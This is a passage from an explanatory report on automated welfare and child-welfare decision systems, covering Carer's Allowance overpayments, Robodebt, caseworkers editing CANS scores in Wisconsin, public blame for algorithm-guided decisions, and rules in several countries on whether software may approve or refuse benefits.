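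Sayce found no evidence that the pay data were wrong, but an alert didn't prove that a carer owed money. The carer might, for example, have deductible expenses or have already reported the change. In 2022–23, staff investigated 50,000 cases and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600, or 25%. If a similar number of alerts went unread and were equally likely to reveal an overpayment, staff missed overpayments in roughly another 12,600 cases.

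Software set the order in which staff saw alerts, based on the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, but not on how far her pay exceeded the limit. An unread alert expired after 187 days unless another arrived for the same carer, which restarted the 187 days. One alert stayed in the system for more than five years. Caseworkers had to deal with each alert the software assigned before they could move to the next, so they couldn't group similar cases.

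The ranking doesn't seem to have helped much. In 2024–25 staff processed 76% of alerts, and the share that revealed an overpayment stayed about the same. As Sayce points out, if the software had put the most productive alerts first, the additional ones should have been less likely to reveal an overpayment.

If DWP staff had read every alert promptly, debts would have stayed small, but some decisions would still have been wrong. Many carers work more hours in some weeks than in others, and the regulations allow DWP to average their earnings. In 2020 DWP issued guidance that left so little room for averaging that staff said they almost never did it. Sayce concluded that the guidance was inconsistent with the regulations. Robodebt made the opposite error by averaging pay that it should have counted fortnight by fortnight. Caseworkers in both countries could therefore misapply the law by following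 their instructions.

The review's foreword credits "evidence from whistleblowing", but doesn't identify who gave the warnings, who received them or when. Taylor's emails are therefore much stronger evidence of how managers responded to an individual employee. There is firmer evidence that the department's leaders knew about the problem. A parliamentary committee made recommendations about it in 2019, and DWP told the committee that the alerts would prevent overpayments. Sayce attributed the failure to a lack of attention from ministers and senior officials, and described the staff she met as committed and empathetic.

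In November 2025 the government accepted the review's key recommendations. It is reassessing overpayments made between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*, and has funded enough staff to process every new alert in 2025–26. It also promised to modernise how it assesses earnings, according to the charity Contact's *Government to reassess Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2025).

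In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance*, the minister, Stephen Timms, said that the issue "doesn't affect many cases". That is true only as a share of all claimants, most of whom have no job. Among those who combined caring with paid work, one in five had an earnings-related overpayment detected between 2019 and 2024. The department had also been measuring the problem against all claimants internally, which may partly explain why it looked small.

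### Why the warnings failed

The taskforce on officials' conduct found that managers at DHS saw criticism as delaying progress and that staff felt unable to raise risks, according to The New Daily. A new feedback form would not help much if it sent complaints to the managers who had to meet the savings targets. Staff need to be able to take warnings to someone who isn't responsible for meeting those targets.

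Staff found it harder to answer an assurance that the scheme was lawful. Taylor could see that a debt was wrong, but a compliance officer can't easily dispute a legal opinion, especially one she hasn't seen. If DHS had been obliged to show its staff the legal advice behind averaging, it would have had to admit that it was still seeking that advice in January 2017.

Other warnings were spread across organisations and not acted on. DHS had the complaints from staff, the Department of Social Services had the unfavourable legal advice, and the tax office had the data. In 2017 a tax office director, Tyson Fawcett, asked DHS to "cease and desist" using the data until it gave an assurance about how it was using them. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) quotes DHS's reply that the government had asked for these measures and the work needed to continue, which did not explain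 how it was using the data. The tax office could have withheld the data until it got a proper answer, but Robodebt continued for another two years.

DWP decided in advance how many Carer's Allowance alerts it would pay staff to read, so alerts could go unread without anyone rejecting them. In a trial in summer 2024, it texted more than 3,500 carers when an alert arrived and identified about 2,500 overpayments. DWP considered the trial too labour-intensive, but the texts warned carers without waiting for a caseworker to reach their case.

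### How often are staff warnings wrong?

Some staff told the Royal Commission anonymously that they had considered averaging illegal "from day one" (Riotact, 2023). They may well have, but they wrote this after the government had conceded that the debts were invalid, and people tend to remember having been more certain than they were. Taylor's email doesn't have this problem because she sent it while DHS was still defending the scheme.

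Even an email from the time doesn't show how often such warnings are right. Suppose agencies introduce 100 systems, 10 of which have serious faults, and staff object to 9 of the faulty systems and 45 of the others. Inquiries into the faulty systems will find that staff warned about 90% of them, which makes the managers' inaction look unreasonable. But only 9 of the 54 systems that staff objected to are faulty, so a manager who receives a warning faces a 17% chance that the system has a serious fault.

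Replacing these invented figures with real ones would require counting warnings about both systems that turned out to work and systems that failed. The Robodebt and Carer's Allowance inquiries couldn't do this because each investigated a single scheme that had already gone wrong. Their findings are good evidence that managers ignored sound warnings, but they don't show how often staff raise false alarms.

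A 17% chance would still justify a quick check, so Campbell could have ordered one without believing Taylor. She could have had experienced officers re-examine a few hundred averaged debts using payslips and employers' records, for a tiny fraction of what the government eventually repaid. Such a check works best when a warning identifies a particular fault, as Taylor's did, because a manager can test much less from a complaint that the new software is terrible.

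The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies genuinely consult front-line staff when designing and introducing a programme, and that they have a process for managers to review and respond to staff feedback. An agency could go further by recording each warning when it arrives and later noting whether it proved right. After a few launches, managers would have some idea of how seriously to take new warnings.

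## Workplace studies of staff who repair system errors or point to the computer

When a caseworker's warnings about a system's errors don't lead to changes, she still has to deal with the next person affected. She can change what she enters until the software produces an acceptable result, which researchers call repair or a workaround, or she can tell the person that the computer decided. Neither response appears in the records as an override, so researchers have mostly had to learn about both by spending time with staff.

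### Editing scores in Wisconsin

Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha based *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* on two years of fieldwork at a non-profit agency that provides child welfare services under contract to the state of Wisconsin. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. Most interviewees were supervisors or specialists in finding children a permanent home. Only two were case managers, the staff who visit families, because most case managers quit within two years and the researchers wanted experienced people.

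The state requires the agency to use an algorithm based on Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), a 104-item questionnaire. The questionnaire's designers meant it to help the people working on a case share information about a child. The algorithm uses the answers to determine which mental health services the child should get, what level of foster home they need (from 1 to 5) and how much the state pays the foster parents. Caseworkers complete the questionnaire within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. They rely on what the foster parents tell them.

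Because the payment falls when the child's behaviour improves, a foster parent who takes a child to therapy and helps her settle down can expect less money after the next assessment. One supervisor said some of these parents got half as much as others who put in no effort.

Staff responded by changing the scores. One of them described a child who became severely ill every year around the holidays, so that a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," she said. If the child's assessment fell in October, the workaround would go roughly like this:

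1. The caseworker goes through the questionnaire with the foster parents. It covers only the past 30 days, and the child has been well.
2. Honest answers would produce a low level of need and a low payment until the next assessment in April.
3. The caseworker knows what happened last December, so she enters scores that describe the child as already ill.
4. The algorithm calculates a higher payment. The foster parent can afford to stop work in December, and the child doesn't have to move.
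5. The state's database now contains an illness that the child didn't have in October. The algorithm may recommend therapy too early, and in April the child may appear to have recovered when nothing has changed.

Other edits are harder to defend. Some foster parents treated the payment for their last child as their standard rate, and pressed case managers to score the next child high enough to match it. Staff also edited scores when the algorithm recommended a residential care centre but no centre had a place, and then put the child in a group home or foster home that wasn't equipped for the child's needs. The edit made the paperwork fit the only placement available and removed the evidence that the child needed more.

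Saxena and Guha prefer to call this "repair work" rather than "gaming", because staff were trying to make the algorithm work for their clients. A programme director told them that CANS was basically policy, and that staff had always bent policy to fit people. That describes the holiday case well, but not a caseworker who gives in to a foster parent's standard rate. Interviews and meetings can't show which kind of case was more common. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said that CANS had harmed social work practice, but nobody compared the edited scores with what honest scoring would have produced.

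Honest scoring wouldn't have made the data neutral either. In an earlier study that Saxena and Guha cite, therapists using CANS were more likely than caseworkers to find mental health needs. The therapists were better trained to find them, but they were also paid to treat the needs they found, whereas caseworkers had to arrange more appointments for each one.

The same agency had built a simpler tool, 7ei, which staff accepted much more readily. A team meets to discuss a child's traumatic experiences and relationships, and scores seven areas. Supervisors then watch how the scores change over time. The tool doesn't set anyone's pay, so staff may have had less reason to distort the scores. But the agency had also trained its staff in the theory behind 7ei and set aside time for the meetings, so pay alone can't explain the difference.

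### What a silent repair hides

Local managers in Wisconsin knew about the workarounds, which people usually object to because they hide a system's defects from managers. Supervisors talked openly about the edits, and the agency's data specialists showed the researchers cases in which payments kept rising because of them. The state had imposed the algorithm, but the state department had only the edited data. Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to raise a payment without attracting attention.

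Policymakers had expected costs to fall as good care reduced children's needs. Anyone checking this in the state's database would have seen some children whose needs kept growing, and might have concluded that the care was bad. The agency couldn't easily correct that impression because it couldn't download its own case data from the state's system to study its practices.

A hypothetical example illustrates how much this kind of silence can matter. Suppose a defect affects 1,000 claims a year, one in ten people harmed by it complains, and managers fix it once they receive 100 reports.

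| What caseworkers do | People harmed per year | Reports per year | Time until the fix | People harmed before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair nothing | 1,000 | 100 | 1 year | 1,000 |
| Silently repair 60% of claims | 400 | 40 | 2.5 years | 1,000 |
| Repair 60% and report each repair | 400 | 640 | 8 weeks | about 60 |

Silent repair protects the 1,500 people whose claims the caseworkers correct over those two and a half years. But it doesn't reduce the number harmed before the system is fixed, because managers still have to wait for the same 100 complaints. Whether a person is harmed also depends on which caseworker she gets. Similarly, when Polish job counsellors chose answers to produce a particular profile, a person's outcome depended on which counsellor she got.

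The calculation assumes that managers act on reports. If they never do, silent repair is better than no repair, since 400 people a year are harmed instead of 1,000. A caseworker who has read about Robodebt could reasonably assume that managers won't act. Reporting also carries a personal risk, because a caseworker who reports a repair may be confessing to a false entry.

An agency could remove some of that risk by giving staff a legitimate way to do what they already do. The CANS form could keep the child's actual score and add a separate field for a need the caseworker expects in the next six months, with a short reason. The foster parent would get the money, the health data would stay accurate, and the state could count how often the 30-day window produced the wrong result. The field would have to be quick to fill in, unlike Poland's written justifications.

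Repairs become riskier when many programmes share data. In September 2016, Rhode Island launched a system with a single store of client information for 48 programmes across several agencies. Route Fifty's *How Rhode Island consolidated its health infrastructure* (2016) reports that the new system replaced a decades-old collection of separate systems, and that some employees had trouble logging in to it.

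Suppose a shared benefits system of this kind can't handle a child who spends half the week with each parent, so it rejects the mother's application for health cover. A caseworker gets the application through by recording the child as living with the mother all week. But the food-aid programme uses the same household record, and the father's claim includes the child. His next payment falls, and he may get a letter accusing him of claiming too much. The caseworker meant well and may never find out, because the father will complain to a different office. With separate systems, her false entry would probably have affected only the health programme.

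### "The computer says no"

The other response, pointing to the computer, is widely known as "computer says no", after a British comedy sketch. In the sketch, a girl arrives at hospital to have her tonsils out, and the receptionist insists she has come for a hip replacement because that is what the screen shows. Örebro University's *The computer says no!* uses the sketch to introduce a research project on how such encounters affect trust in public services.

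In a 2016 study of automated decisions in Swedish national agencies, Wihlborg, Larsson and Hedström suggested that a civil servant can ally with either the automated system or the citizen. In these terms, the Wisconsin caseworkers allied with their clients and the receptionist allies with the system. The distinction is useful, but some officials have no choice, and a claimant who is told "the system decided" can't tell whether the official has one.

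Some officials have no power to change the result, as when two paydays fell in one Universal Credit assessment period under the old rules. Officials may also be unable to correct an error because the data belong to a different organisation, according to *The agency of algorithms* (Peeters, 2020), a review of 63 publications. Many Dutch agencies, for example, base their decisions on the civil registry. If the registry has the wrong address for someone, the agency paying her benefit usually depends on that address and can't correct it. The registry can correct the address but doesn't decide the benefit. An official who blames the computer in this situation is telling the truth, but would be more helpful if she also said whom to contact.

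Other officials can change a decision but can't explain it. Peeters cites Keddell's research on child protection staff in New Zealand, who had reservations about predictive tools that they couldn't explain to families, although they were accountable for decisions based on them. Rule-based systems should be easier to explain. Jenny Eriksson Lundström, a researcher quoted in Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025), says they make it clear which factors count and how they led to a decision. But this only helps staff who can see the rules, and a clerk whose screen shows only "refused" can't explain the decision to a claimant either. The agency can fix this by displaying the rule and the data behind each refusal, whereas a complicated statistical model may not have an explanation that would make sense to a family.

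Other officials could act but don't. The Dutch agencies were still legally responsible for their own decisions, and an official who doubted an address could have asked the person where she lived. According to Peeters, agencies tended to accept registry data without looking at the person's actual situation, because nobody had an incentive to check. He calls this satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option to save effort. He also notes that people lose skills they don't use. An official who has accepted the system's answers for years may no longer know how to reach her own.

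An agency could find out which of these problems it has by sending the same test case, with a planted error, to several offices. If some officials correct the error while others say the system won't let them, then the system allows the correction. If nobody corrects it, the agency could ask each official to explain the result, which would show whether they had noticed the error but couldn't correct it.

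Officials who point to the computer may also assume that somebody else is checking it. The Swedish National Audit Office (2020) examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner drivers' permits. The three agencies worked systematically to ensure that the software functioned correctly, but their manual checks of cases with a high risk of fraud and error were inadequate. Software that functions correctly can still produce a wrong decision from wrong information, and an official who talks to the claimant is often well placed to notice such errors.

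### Does following the algorithm protect officials from blame?

Pointing to the computer may also be a way to avoid blame. The legal scholar Harry Surden describes a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, everyone can see that the judge ignored a warning, so following the score is safer for the judge. The same reasoning would apply to a child-protection screener or a fraud investigator.

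Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested how advice to a judge affects how much the American public blames the judge for a bad outcome. In every version of their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The researchers varied whether the judge decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and whether the advice was to release or imprison the driver. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10. Because the decision and the death were always the same, any difference in blame had to come from the advice.

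In the first experiment, with samples of 923 and 1,842 people, a judge who followed the algorithm got about 0.8 points more blame (9% of the scale) than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected its advice got about half a point more (6%). If Surden were right, following the algorithm should have reduced the blame. The two increases did not differ significantly, and whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer made no significant difference. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended release, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

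The second experiment, with 1,423 people, compared only a judge who decided alone, one who followed the algorithm and one who rejected its advice. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, and no longer statistically significant. The algorithm's advice probably made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

Surden may be partly right about people who trust experts most, though the average result doesn't show this. Among people who read about a judge rejecting the algorithm, those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. Ozer and colleagues also report that about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm came from a feeling that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. They warn that this result isn't very robust, and the extra blame itself was not distinguishable from zero in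 the second experiment.

In a survey experiment in the Netherlands with 2,483 participants, people held a public body just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by its staff. They held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside developer had, so an agency that buys its software may escape some blame in a way that the judge in the American experiments could not.

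These experiments don't settle the matter for caseworkers. Releasing a driver who then kills someone is the kind of mistake that makes the news, but the public rarely hears about it when a benefit officer follows a mistaken flag and a family loses its income. The officer has to worry about her managers' reaction, and they often see only part of her record. At Allegheny County's monthly meetings about overrides, for example, a wrong decision that agreed with the tool would not have come up as an override. An experiment on managers would have to show them both mistakes made by following the tool and mistakes made by overriding it, and see which they punished.

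Officials may also act on a mistaken belief about blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright thinks judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation if something went wrong. Bail records can't confirm a motive, and the judges may simply have trusted the recommendation. But if she is right, they expected the public to blame them less than it would have, at least going by these experiments.

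### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people wrongly hold a human responsible for what an automated system did when that person had limited control over it. This is almost the reverse of Surden's worry. The term comes from the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash and protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person takes the impact and the technology is protected. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of an Air France airliner, and from the media coverage of them.

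An official is in a moral crumple zone only if she had little control over a decision and was blamed for it anyway. The American experiments meet only the second condition. The judge was free to ignore the algorithm, so people could reasonably hold the judge responsible. The results show that an official can't count on passing the blame to the software, which must be true for Elish's theory to hold, but they don't show that people blame officials unfairly.

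Peeters applies the idea to the New Zealand social workers, who were accountable for tools they couldn't explain. This case is closer, although being accountable on paper isn't the same as taking the blame after something goes wrong. The Detroit police detective disciplined after a false facial-recognition match did take the blame, but he could have looked for other evidence before the arrest, so he had more control than the theory requires.

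Repair can make a caseworker's position worse. Suppose the algorithm in Wisconsin recommended residential care for a child, but there were no places, so the caseworker entered a false, lower score and the child went to a foster home that wasn't equipped for the child's needs. If the child comes to harm there, an investigator will find the false score in the file but no record of the shortage. The placement will look like the caseworker's decision, even though she had very little control over where the child went.

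In Robodebt and Carer's Allowance, by contrast, the inquiries mainly criticised the people at the top. One possible reason is scale, since a single wrong arrest can be traced to a named officer, but nobody can plausibly blame one careless officer for hundreds of thousands of identical debts. Most errors also never lead to an inquiry that could establish who knew what.

The evidence so far supports the claim that officials keep the blame when they follow an algorithm, but it doesn't show that they usually take the blame for failures they couldn't have prevented. Researchers could test this by repeating the American experiments with a benefit officer in place of the judge and varying how much control she had. In the first version she could reject the flag after an hour with the file, in the second she had only five minutes, and in the third the system wouldn't let her reject it. If participants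 blamed her equally in all three, Elish would be right about caseworkers too.

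## Rules that automate approvals and leave refusals to officials

An agency that can't carefully check every case can let software approve benefits on its own but allow only officials to refuse them. The argument for this is that a wrong approval costs the state money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay her rent while she appeals. Officials should therefore spend their limited time on the people who might get nothing.

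Suppose a wrong approval costs $1,000, a human check costs $50, and the agency counts the harm of a wrong refusal as $10,000. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is eligible, and assume officials always decide correctly. Approving automatically is cheaper than checking if 1,000(1 − *p*) is less than 50, which means the applicant's chance of being ineligible is below 5%. Refusing automatically is cheaper than checking if 10,000*p* is less than 50, which means the applicant's chance of being eligible is below 0.5%.

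On these figures, the agency needs much stronger evidence to automate a refusal than an approval, but some automated refusals would still be justified. A complete ban on them makes more sense if the agency can't distinguish applicants who have a 0.5% chance of being eligible from those who have a 30% chance.

### Automated refusals in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that from April 2022 people could apply only online. Software checked government databases and applicants' bank accounts, and in many cases its result was final.

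The software counted any bank deposit as income, so an unemployed woman could lose the grant if her brother sent her money to pass on to their mother. The databases were also out of date and could list people as employed after they had lost their jobs. People could appeal, but again only online.

The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley thinks the system may have excluded millions of people who were entitled to the grant. The fall doesn't show how many, because the regulations also changed and some people may have been unable to apply online. But the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, so the grant probably didn't reach a great many of them.

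In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026. Gaffley does not read the judgment as a ban on automated decisions. He warns that a government victory could set a precedent for putting digital efficiency above constitutional safeguards.

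Under an approval-only rule, the deposit would have sent the sister's application to an official, who could have asked her about it. But spending ten minutes on each of 10 million applications would take 1,000 officials about a year.

### Who may refuse under other rules

The US health programme Medicare has such a rule in its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies screen requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Software can help to approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request doesn't meet Medicare's conditions.

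Under German law, by contrast, software can refuse as well as approve if the rule is clear enough. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the agency has no discretion or room for judgement. These conditions would not necessarily have prevented South Africa's mistake, because a rule as crude as "any deposit counts as income" also leaves no room for judgement and is therefore easy to automate.

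Most German benefits come under a separate provision, Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. It allows an agency to automate a decision fully unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would have missed.

### New Zealand's promise and its law

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development came close to the approval-only design in 2025. The government planned to make people reapply for Jobseeker Support every six months instead of every year, which would double the number of reapplications. According to RNZ's *AI use for job seekers* (2025), the ministry said that software would renew the benefit if a person passed a series of simple checks, and that staff would make any decision to decline.

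Automating simple approvals can save a lot of staff time. More than 900,000 people received New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment in June 2022. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) estimates that granting it by hand would occupy about 600 staff for eight weeks, or roughly 12 minutes per person, even though most of those people would get the payment anyway.

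But the ministry's promise about refusals isn't in its rules for automated decisions, either in the Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision Making Standard* (2022) or in the version in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). Before launching a system, the ministry must assess whether the system will deny people their correct entitlement. After a decision, a person has to review it only if someone challenges it. The reviewer must have the power to correct the decision and to consider more than the software did. The ministry may even automate decisions that require judgement, if the manager responsible accepts any remaining legal risk.

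The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill then gave the ministry much broader power to automate. On the morning of 29 May, Menéndez March was still expecting the bill's first reading (*Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, 2026). The minister announced that it had passed its third reading the same day (National Party, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). It received royal assent on 4 June 2026 (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026), and most of it took effect on 1 July.

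Since 2023, New Zealand law had allowed the ministry to approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power" under certain provisions, mainly on child support payments. The *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* removed the list of permitted subjects, according to its explanatory note. In return, the Standard must now cover seven topics, including bias and human oversight, and the ministry must consult the Human Rights Commission as well as the Privacy Commissioner before changing it.

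CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* objects that the ministry itself decides which cases are "straightforward", and that it can change the Standard without going to Parliament. The second point is slightly too strong, since the ministry can no longer drop human oversight from the Standard, though it could still weaken what the Standard requires. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) asked for a review of the Standard before the ministry expanded automation. The ministry did review it, but the office remained concerned about such a broad power, according to the Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement to Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026).

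### Automatic suspensions for people who don't reply

New Zealand now automates some decisions to stop payments. A July notice in the New Zealand Gazette, also titled *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), covers two benefits for people who look after someone else's child. Software continues the payments if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends them if she doesn't reply by the deadline. If she reports a change, a member of staff considers the case.

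The rule for children who turn 18 reverses the approval-only design. A caregiver can continue to receive benefit for an 18-year-old who is still in education and financially dependent. Until September 2026, if the caregiver didn't reply to a letter from the Ministry of Social Development, software kept the child on the benefit until the end of the year. Software now removes the child, and only a member of staff can decide that the child should stay. The ministry acknowledged that this might be less efficient than the old process, but expected it to reduce overpayments. This is the only change in the bill that the ministry expects to save money, about NZ$20.5 million over five years. That total doesn't show how much would come from young people who had left education and how much from entitled families who didn't reply.

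From 30 November, software will also suspend some health-related benefits if updated medical evidence doesn't arrive in time. For the main health-related benefits, the law defers the deadline for people in hospital or residential care. Others can get up to 40 more working days if they have a good reason and ask before the deadline, which a severely depressed person who has stopped opening their post is unlikely to do.

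| Rule | Who can approve or continue payment | Who can refuse or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker renewals, New Zealand (as promised in 2025) | Software | Staff |
| Benefits for carers of other people's children, New Zealand | Software, if nothing has changed | Software, if the carer doesn't reply |
| Children turning 18, New Zealand | Staff | Software, if the caregiver doesn't reply |
| WISeR, United States | Software or a clinician | A clinician |
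| General administrative law, Germany | Software, if legislation allows it and no judgement is needed | The same |
| Social Relief of Distress, South Africa (2022 rules) | Software | Software |

### What officers see once the easy approvals have gone

Even a system that can only approve applications can make refusal more likely for the people it sends to officers. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 8,000 are eligible. Software approves 7,000 applicants and leaves the other 3,000 to officers.

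| | Eligible | Not eligible | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Approved by software | 6,900 | 100 | 99% |
| Left to officers | 1,100 | 1,900 | 37% |

An officer who used to approve four in five applications would now be right to refuse almost two in three. Simon McCallum, an AI expert at Victoria University of Wellington, told RNZ that staff in this position start to see everyone as a problem.

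This can happen even if the officer isn't prejudiced. Suppose documents are missing twice as often from ineligible applicants' files as from eligible applicants' files. Among all 10,000 applications, a person with a missing document would have a 67% chance of being eligible, but among the 3,000 left to officers, the chance would be 22%. An officer who refused such people without asking any questions would usually be right, but she would wrongly refuse every eligible person with a missing document. She can avoid this by asking for the document, if she has time.

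The laboratory experiments described earlier can't show how large this effect is, because they didn't give participants a queue from which software had removed the easy approvals. It would also be hard to hide from officials that the software didn't approve a file, since under an approval-only rule they ordinarily receive only those files.

An agency could mix other files into the officers' queue, as the DWP does with Universal Credit advances. If it added about 820 of the software's approvals, unmarked, half of the files in the queue would belong to eligible people. Officers would have 27% more work, but if they checked properly they would also find about 12 of the 100 wrong approvals. Nobody would have to wait longer if the agency paid those 820 people immediately and gave officers copies of their applications.

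### Longer waits and later debts

In the example, 6,900 eligible people get an immediate answer and 1,100 wait for an officer. Those who wait are unlikely to be a random selection. If the software checks whether earnings have changed, a casual worker will join the queue at almost every renewal, while someone with no earnings rarely will. The ministry told RNZ that its renewal checks use no demographic information, but this doesn't prevent unequal waits, because some groups do more casual work than others.

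The Standard's remedy for bias could add to the problem. If the ministry can't sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process, it must involve staff. This protects the affected group from biased software but may put its members in the slower queue. Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* reports the public service union PSA's view that staff already have heavier workloads and less capacity, which would lengthen the wait.

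Wrong approvals can also hurt the people who receive them. If each of the 100 ineligible people is overpaid $50 a week until an annual review, each will have been overpaid $2,600. If the agency then demands the money back, someone who may have answered every question truthfully is left in debt, as happened to some British carers. An agency that wants mistakes in the claimant's favour to do little harm should be prepared to write some of them off, or at least find them quickly. New Zealand requires staff to consider asking for more information before continuing a benefit if someone has reported no change in income or certain costs for three years. This is a sensible check on outdated information, but it means staff examine some continuations while software suspends payments to people who don't reply.

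There is little public data on how this works in New Zealand. The Standard requires the ministry to monitor its systems but not to publish waiting times, wrong approvals or the share of refusals that reviewers overturn. When asked how many complaints it had received about automated decisions, the ministry replied that it had no count because it doesn't sort complaints by topic (Ministry of Social Development, *Official Information Act request*, 2025). The teams involved knew of no complaints, but that doesn't establish that nobody had complained.

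Requiring a person to make every refusal also does not guarantee real scrutiny. Michigan reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its investigators had handled. In WISeR, the screening companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when they avert unnecessary treatment. Their clinicians may read every file carefully, but the companies have a financial reason to prefer refusals. Medicare could check the refusals by having independent clinicians decide a random sample of them again, without seeing the first decision.

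### The case for letting software refuse

A quick refusal can help an applicant who has forgotten a document. In Australia, up to 40% of student benefit claims were incomplete, and students waited an average of up to nine weeks to find out. iTnews' *Govt touts early wins in billion-dollar WPIT project* reports that, according to the minister, rejecting incomplete claims immediately cut the average response time to five weeks.

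That figure doesn't by itself show that students got money sooner. If 40% of students were rejected immediately and the other 60% still waited nine weeks, the average wait would fall to 5.4 weeks. But the backlog also fell 56%, from 80,000 claims to 35,000, so complete claims may have been processed faster too. Students could certainly correct their applications earlier.

Software also applies a rule the same way to everyone, so it wouldn't have refused a Dutch student a grant for arriving by car.

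Automating the most obvious refusals could even improve the officers' work. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,900 ineligible people in the example gave ages below the minimum for the benefit. If software refuses them, officers have 2,000 files left instead of 3,000, and 55% of the remaining applicants are eligible. Officers can then spend 50% more time on each file and have less reason to expect a refusal.

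This works because the refusal depends on a fact the applicant supplied. An agency could show her the date of birth she entered, explain the age limit and let her correct a typing error before the decision takes effect. South Africa's software, by contrast, inferred income from a deposit, and New Zealand's suspends a payment when the recipient hasn't replied. In both cases the person may have an explanation the agency hasn't heard, so an official should try to contact her before the money stops.
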